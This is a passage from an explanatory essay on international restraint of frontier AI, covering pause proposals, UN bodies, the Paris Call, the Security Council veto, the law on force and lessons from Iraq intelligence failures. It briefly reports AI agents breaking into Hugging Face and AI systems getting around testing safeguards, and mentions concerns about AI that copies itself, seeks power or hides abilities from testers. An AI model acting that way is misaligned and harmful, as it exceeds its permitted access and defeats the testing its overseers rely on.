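Finke recommends a five-year limit. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for further development, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or end it. A member could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events, such as an outside country buying enough chips to catch up. Finke chose four months because that is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre.

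The rule for what happens when members disagree may matter more than the number of years the pause is set to last. If an extension needs everyone's consent, a country that wants to race can end the pause by refusing. A country that benefits from the pause can prolong it if lifting it requires unanimous agreement. Finke suggests that the consent of some members might be enough, but the United States and China would probably both insist on being among them.

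Plan A leaves such disputes to bargaining. In its scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning on the job. American regulators consider it dangerous, and the president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until Xi agrees to a joint ban. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments would want to know how disputes would be settled before they signed. The Plan A team replied that open research and case-by-case bargaining would still be better than the present situation, and invited suggestions for a better system. That is a reasonable defence of starting without a full set of rules, but it provides no procedure for the most contentious decision, when to end the pause.

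### Restarting with more chips

If an agreement collapsed after several years, the race would resume with far more chips than before. The AI Futures Project calls this unused compute "dry tinder". If compute doubled every six months for five years, it would grow about a thousandfold. By Gan's formula, progress that would take 18 months at the start of the pause would then take about one month. If compute doubled only every nine months, the same progress would take about two and a half months.

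Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal broke down, each country could destroy the other's data centres, so that the race would resume with roughly as much compute as before the agreement. The treaty would then include the kind of threat that Hendrycks and his co-authors proposed.

The critic of Plan A replied that each government would be giving its greatest rival the power to cripple its economy. China might use that power for ordinary strategic reasons if its own economy depended less on AI chips. A government might also destroy data centres by mistake, because a dangerous AI project is hard to recognise. The threat would discourage both sides from leaving the agreement, but also from signing it.

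Plan A aims to end the pause instead with AI systems that researchers have shown to be aligned. Around 2040, governments would give those systems the final say over a few catastrophic decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to make policy. Alexander writes that if the systems then wanted to spend until 2100 making sure superintelligence was safe, people should let them. Both governments would first have to believe that the systems were aligned, including those the other country had built.

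In Gan's simulations with the AI Futures Project's risk figures, a two-year joint pause cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 7 per cent if the first country to reach top-expert AI can also end the danger from the other country's project. If it can't, and the other project runs to completion, the pause cuts the chance only from 99 to 79 per cent. Much of the remaining danger comes from the follower, whose safety research Gan assumes is half as productive as the leader's. The leader therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research during the pause, even with a rival it expects to race afterwards.

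## United Nations action, and who would decide and answer for restraint

The United States and China would decide most of the terms of any pause, including when it ended, yet nearly four in five people live in other countries. Those countries' governments have a vote at the United Nations, but the UN's work on AI so far consists mainly of meetings and appeals.

### The scientific panel and the global dialogue

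The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who summarise research each year, much as the UN's climate panel does. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The panel must not prescribe policies, and both bodies must keep to non-military matters. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against.

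Leaving out military matters excludes much of what makes restraint difficult, because governments fear a rival's military lead. Shared evidence could still help if it brought American and Chinese estimates of the danger closer together. Aguirre (2026) recounts in *Statement* that on 21 September 2026 the panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling" after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence.

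### The missed deadline for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI. They wanted the lines in force, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* notes that senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed, but their chief executives did not.

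The signatories did not specify the red lines. Many of them had signed an earlier statement against AI that copies itself without permission, seeks power, launches cyberattacks on its own or hides its abilities from testers. Leaving the red lines unspecified probably made it easier to gather signatures, but it gave governments no text to negotiate. Transformer expected American opposition to keep the call from changing much. The deadline is weeks away, and governments have not agreed on any red lines.

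### From New York to Bridgetown

On the day of the panel's warning, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched an appeal. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards. The appeal started with 22 leaders from 20 countries, according to the Finnish announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). A day later, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The leaders wanted mandatory testing of frontier models, shared incident reports and possibly a UN-backed institution to oversee the models (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026).

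On 22 September António Guterres used his last address to world leaders as Secretary-General to ask for "responsible pacing" of AI, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council, and all three asked for international cooperation and common testing standards. Trump preferred a domestic arrangement, and that month he also brought technology executives together to sign an agreement that relied mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

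On 23 November, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight. They could begin by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that companies must also be accountable, as makers of aircraft and medicines are, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

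This timetable may not hold. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. In 2023 he asked states to conclude a treaty by 2026 on weapons that choose their own targets. In his November speech to the Council, he was still asking them to start negotiating one.

The Bridgetown summit also showed what many poorer countries want from an AI agreement. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also supported human control of frontier models. A treaty that only imposed limits would have little appeal to these countries.

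### The Paris Call

President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers on 9 November, most of them by video. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The six governments among its first signers were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, and four civil society groups. Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom had joined by the next day, according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The Dutch list no longer included the Japanese company Sakana AI.

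The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Bessent took part in the discussion anyway.

The signers agreed to work on a common framework for evaluating frontier models, to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to share warnings of serious incidents. Governments promised whistleblowers confidential channels and protection from retaliation. Developers promised to disclose known risks and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them much discretion.

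One promise directly concerns research, because it requires developers to be able to shut down their models during training and internal use as well as after release. This covers systems like the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face break-in. But the declaration doesn't say when developers must shut a model down, and it sets no common limit on risk. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

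The signers have more leverage than one would expect from so few governments. Dutch and Japanese companies make essential chip-manufacturing equipment, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If the signers made access to their machines and markets conditional on the promises in the declaration, they could press companies whose own governments had refused to sign. Aguirre wants every country to exclude companies that fail basic safety requirements, but none of the nine governments promised to do this in Paris.

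### What binds anyone

None of these texts legally obliges a government or company to slow frontier research. The General Assembly can only recommend, and the Paris Call is a political declaration with no penalties. The European Union's AI Act does bind companies that sell in Europe. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, but it doesn't cap training.

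Declarations can still prepare the way for law. Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that warnings from company leaders demand urgent international legal efforts to regulate AI. Harold Koh, a former legal adviser to the US State Department, has done similar work without a treaty. When talks on cyberattacks stalled, he and other lawyers published statements, each signed by more than 100 experts, on how existing law applied to such attacks. The UN later quoted the group's work. Harvard Law School's *Protecting human rights in the age of AI* quotes Koh as saying that governments faced with firmly declared norms "tend to accept them".

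Koh's method could work for incident reports or testing, which require little sacrifice from a state. The United States would risk a lead it values by accepting a limit on frontier research, and it would gain nothing in return from a declaration by lawyers.

### Deciding for other countries

A government doesn't need other countries' permission to restrict laboratories on its own territory, so the United States and China could agree to slow their own companies without asking Brazil or India, even though the added safety and the delay would affect people there too. Their agreement couldn't oblige Brazil or India to restrict their own laboratories, because under the law of treaties an agreement can't impose duties on a country that hasn't consented to it. MIRI's draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

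The two governments could exert a lot of pressure without legal authority, for example by refusing to sell chips to non-members. Guterres thinks countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, as EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), whose signers include former presidents and AI researchers from several continents, likewise rejects treating AI as a race among a few countries and companies.

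Negotiations that include all 193 UN member states take years, and a government that wanted no limit could delay them indefinitely. It would be reasonable for the countries with frontier laboratories to agree quickly on limits for themselves, while other countries had a say in rules that applied to them and in how everyone shared the benefits. Those other countries could also have seats on the body that decides when to lift a limit, since a mistaken decision would affect them too.

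The campaigner Andrea Miotti argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) that no country has an interest in AI that could wipe out humanity. Governments would readily consent to a treaty if they all believed this, but they disagree about how likely such a disaster is, and a small country might prefer a slight risk of it to permanent dependence on an American-Chinese monopoly.

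### The Security Council and its veto

The UN Security Council is the one body that could impose a limit on every country. The UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions, and the Council has used this power to make general rules. Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to stop private groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Supporters saw the resolution as a quick way to close a dangerous gap, while critics objected that fifteen governments had legislated for the whole world.

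A similar resolution on AI would need nine of fifteen votes and no veto from the United States, China, Russia, Britain or France. Even if those five agreed, they would need four of the ten elected members, so seven elected members could block it by withholding their votes. This gives smaller states some protection, though the great powers can pressure them one by one.

The veto prevents fair enforcement, because the United States and China could each block any measure against itself. A limit would then strictly bind countries without a veto, such as Brazil, but bind the two leading countries only as long as they wished. The veto also protects each of them from a majority organised by its rival, which is what Stalin feared in 1946. Without that protection neither would join, and a limit that excluded them would be nearly useless. A better arrangement might let a great power veto sanctions,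 but not fact-finding or the publication of what inspectors found.

### What polls and bills show about consent

Surveys suggest that many people want more caution than their governments do. The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in 2025, and about 64 per cent said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. Only 5 per cent favoured fast, unregulated development. The institute campaigns on the issue, and the wording of a question influences people who haven't thought much about the subject.

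Attitudes also differ between countries. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, a median of 34 per cent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned. Half of Americans were mainly concerned, compared with 16 per cent of South Koreans. Majority support for a slowdown in the United States therefore can't be taken to represent opinion in the rest of the world.

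General support for caution does not mean support for a particular treaty. Someone who wants AI to slow down may still object to foreign inspectors, higher prices or bombing a data centre.

Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that Senator Bernie Sanders presented a bill on 23 September, the day the company heads briefed the Security Council. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry. A permanent ban goes further than the view of those Americans in the 2025 poll who would allow development once it was safe. The bill shows that a ban has entered national politics, but one senator's proposal is not evidence that voters accept a ban.

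Only a vote in Congress would provide that kind of consent, but an American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies. A formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents often avoid that vote by signing less formal agreements, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but a successor can withdraw from those more easily.

### The law on force

Some proposals rely on cyberattacks or air strikes if a state refuses to stop. The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another unless the Security Council authorises it or they are defending themselves against an armed attack (Center for International Policy, *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*).

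Training an AI model isn't an armed attack. Many lawyers accept that a state may act in self-defence shortly before an attack begins, a view dating to a British raid in 1837 on the *Caroline*, an American steamboat supplying Canadian rebels. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, wrote that the need for self-defence must be instant and overwhelming, with no time to deliberate. A government's fear of what a rival might do with a future AI system would fall well short of this standard.

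The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. Israel argued that it had to act before the reactor could help Iraq build a bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. An AI training run is even further from an attack than the reactor was, since its result is uncertain and its owner may never use it as a weapon.

A defender of pre-emption could reply that Webster's test assumes the victim will get a last chance to act. If a completed superintelligence could disable every defence, that chance might come during training. Some governments and lawyers do consider whether a state is facing its last chance to act, mostly in terrorism cases. But even on this view, somebody must be planning an attack, and the state must have evidence of it. If the fear is that the rival will lose control by accident, there is no planned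 attack. And if fear of a future imbalance were accepted as a reason for war, China could bomb American data centres on the same grounds.

These rules also cover covert sabotage. A group of legal experts who studied cyberwarfare at NATO's invitation agreed in 2013 that Stuxnet was a use of force because it destroyed equipment, but they disagreed on whether it was also an armed attack. The law is less settled for an operation that corrupts a training run without destroying equipment.

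A treaty could change its members' legal position, since they might agree in advance to certain measures on their own territory. MIRI's draft would also allow attacks on countries that hadn't joined. But the UN Charter prevails over other treaties, so two countries can't give themselves a right to bomb a third by signing one. They would need authorization from the Security Council, which could act against a small state but never against one that holds a veto.

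Once a war has started, separate rules govern which targets are lawful, but they don't justify starting it. *Clouds of war*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says that a data centre serving both civilians and an army may then become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite advantage.

The strikes on Iran in 2026 show how little the UN Charter's prohibition on force restrains a powerful state. The United States told the Security Council in a letter that it had acted in self-defence. Finucane (2026), in *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, finds no legal basis in the letter. A group of international law experts called the start of the campaign "a clear violation" of the Charter in a statement on the website Just Security, but the war continued. Still, the law makes it harder for an attacker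 to win allies, and the United States thought it necessary to offer a legal argument.

### The weapons that Iraq did not have

A state can also attack for reasons that turn out to be false. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged in a formal estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, presented much of the case to the Security Council. The invasion began the next month. The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team of more than a thousand people, then searched for the weapons.

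| Claim | Main evidence offered | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | Purchases of strong aluminium tubes, said to be for centrifuges | The programme had ended in 1991, and the tubes were for rockets |
| Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories | An Iraqi informant in Germany, code-named Curveball | The laboratories didn't exist, and he later admitted lying |
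| Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger | Documents describing a sale | The documents were forgeries |
| Iraq had 100 to 500 tons of chemical agents | Gaps in old records and satellite images of trucks | Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991, and only old shells remained |

Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the ability to resume weapons work, and he had deceived inspectors before. American agencies had also underestimated his nuclear programme in 1991, so they had reason to fear missing something again. But some government experts had doubted the evidence before the war. The US Energy Department, which knew centrifuges best, thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were for rockets. UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 and carried out more than 700 inspections without finding the suspected weapons.

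The inquiries came after the invasion of Iraq. A US Senate committee reported in 2004 that most of the key judgements were overstated or unsupported by the intelligence. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all of them, but it had no authority to examine how politicians had used the intelligence. A Senate report addressed that question in 2008. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review criticised the handling of the evidence. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in July 2016, thirteen years after the invasion, found that ministers had presented the evidence with unjustified certainty. A Dutch commission decided in 2010 that the war had lacked an adequate legal mandate. These investigations gave the public a detailed account, but no leader faced prosecution for the war.

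### A claim about a hidden AI project

A government accusing a rival of secret AI research would probably have similar evidence. Chips, like aluminium tubes, have innocent uses, and an insider may be lying or mistaken. A country can't easily prove that it has no hidden data centre or extra copy of a model, and a suspicious analyst may take the lack of evidence as a sign of skilful concealment.

Repeated reports can also create false confidence. The effect of a report on the odds of guilt is

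odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the report if guilty ÷ chance of the report if innocent)

Suppose one in twenty suspected sites hides a forbidden project, and an informant would report a project 80 per cent of the time when there is one and 10 per cent of the time when there isn't. One report multiplies the odds by eight and raises the probability from 5 to about 30 per cent. A second, independent report would raise it to 77 per cent. If the second informant merely repeats the first, the probability stays at about 30 per cent, but an official who doesn't know this will think the case is strong. Powell told the Council that four sources had described the mobile laboratories. Most of the detail came from Curveball, and American intelligence had already identified another of the four as a fabricator.

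AI would make such mistakes harder to avoid. Governments could have given the inspectors in Iraq several more months at little risk, but a government that feared rapid recursive self-improvement might think it had only weeks. If it secretly sabotaged an AI project, no Security Council debate would expose weak evidence beforehand, and there might be no inquiry afterward.

### Privacy, competition and concentrated power

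Restraint would also burden people who had done nothing wrong. MIRI's proposed research ban, for example, would limit free expression, and enforcing it would intrude on privacy. International human rights law allows limits on both for national security, provided they are lawful, necessary and proportionate. China has signed but not ratified the main treaty on these rights.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative shows how such powers can go wrong. The department launched the programme in 2018 to pursue Chinese economic espionage, but also used it to prosecute academics for failing to disclose ties to Chinese institutions. Nearly 90 per cent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, by MIT Technology Review's count. Several prominent cases collapsed, and the department ended the programme in 2022. Many AI researchers in the United States were born in China, so they would be the obvious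 suspects under a research ban.

Limits can also favour established companies, a complaint Palihapitiya made about Amodei's plan. A freeze on new computing capacity would protect the companies that already had the most. Regulators could reduce this advantage by reserving part of any permitted growth for newcomers, though that would slow research only if the total stayed fixed.

Concentrated political power is the more serious danger. Officials who enforced a strict limit would know where every large computing cluster was and what it was running. If they exempted their government's military projects, the limit would turn frontier AI into a government monopoly. Under a joint American-Chinese authority, each government might hold the other to the limit, or the two might share the monopoly and exclude everyone else.

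These are strong objections, but leaving companies alone also imposes burdens on others. Hugging Face never agreed to be part of OpenAI's experiment, and nobody outside the companies voted on how much risk the companies should take. The Elders point out that people expect governments to put public safety before profit. International law offers some support for this complaint. In 1941 a tribunal held Canada responsible for fumes from a private smelter that damaged farmland in the United States, and established that a state must not let its territory be used to cause serious harm in another. Applied to AI, this rule would make a government answerable for a dangerous laboratory it had failed to supervise, although it would be hard to prove the harm in advance.

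Who bears the burden of proof should depend on the measure. It is fair to ask a company to show that an experiment with possible worldwide consequences is safe before running it, but a government should have to prove its case before it searches a researcher's home or bombs a building.

### Possible remedies

Judges could approve intrusive inspections in advance. American law requires a warrant for an inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention if the site's owner doesn't consent. But the same law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, even though the treaty doesn't allow this. An international panel could issue warrants without depending on the host government, but a great power might still refuse entry. Secret courts tend to side with the agencies that appear before them. The American court for foreign intelligence surveillance rejected only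 about a dozen of more than 33,000 applications in its first three decades, though its judges required changes to many others before approving them.

Mixed inspection teams would make it harder for one country to invent a violation. Argentina and Brazil have used them since 1991, with inspectors from each country visiting the other's nuclear plants under a joint agency. An AI inspectorate should also include people from countries other than the United States and China, because those two might agree to overlook each other's violations. Mixed teams don't prevent spying, however. In the 1990s American intelligence used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government.

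Inspectors could publish their findings, including dissenting opinions. The UN inspectors' reports on Iraq were public before the war and were far more accurate than the American estimate, but the governments that wanted to invade did so anyway. Publication works best when a decision still depends on other people's votes. AI inspectors would have to withhold technical details that could help someone build a dangerous model, so a few outside experts would need to see the full report.

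Courts have a mixed record. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had unlawfully used force against Nicaragua. The United States ignored the judgment and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance. China also rejected a 2016 ruling on its claims in the South China Sea. Courts have done more for individuals. In 2008 the European Union's highest court annulled measures that had frozen the assets of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman on a UN terrorism list, because he had never had a fair hearing. The next year, the Security Council set up an independent review for people on the list. Researchers or companies punished under an AI agreement could have the same right of appeal from the start.

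Legislative approval is a weak safeguard when legislators are poorly informed. The US Congress authorised the Iraq war in October 2002, and the British House of Commons approved it the following March by 412 votes to 149. Few members of Congress had read the full classified estimate, which contained the dissents about the aluminium tubes. In 2013 the Commons, remembering Iraq, narrowly rejected military action in Syria. Before any attack on an AI project, a committee with full access to the intelligence should hear directly from the analysts who dissent. If secrecy or haste rules that out, the committee could at least review every operation within a fixed time afterwards.

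Expiry dates force governments to justify a power again. The 2002 American authorisation to use force against Iraq had none. The Trump administration cited it when killing an Iranian general, Qassem Soleimani, in January 2020, and Congress repealed it only in December 2025. Powers to search and sabotage could lapse every year or two unless legislatures renewed them. The limit on AI could run longer, so that governments could correct abuses without restarting the race. If the powers lapsed, governments would have to enforce the limit by other means until legislatures restored them.
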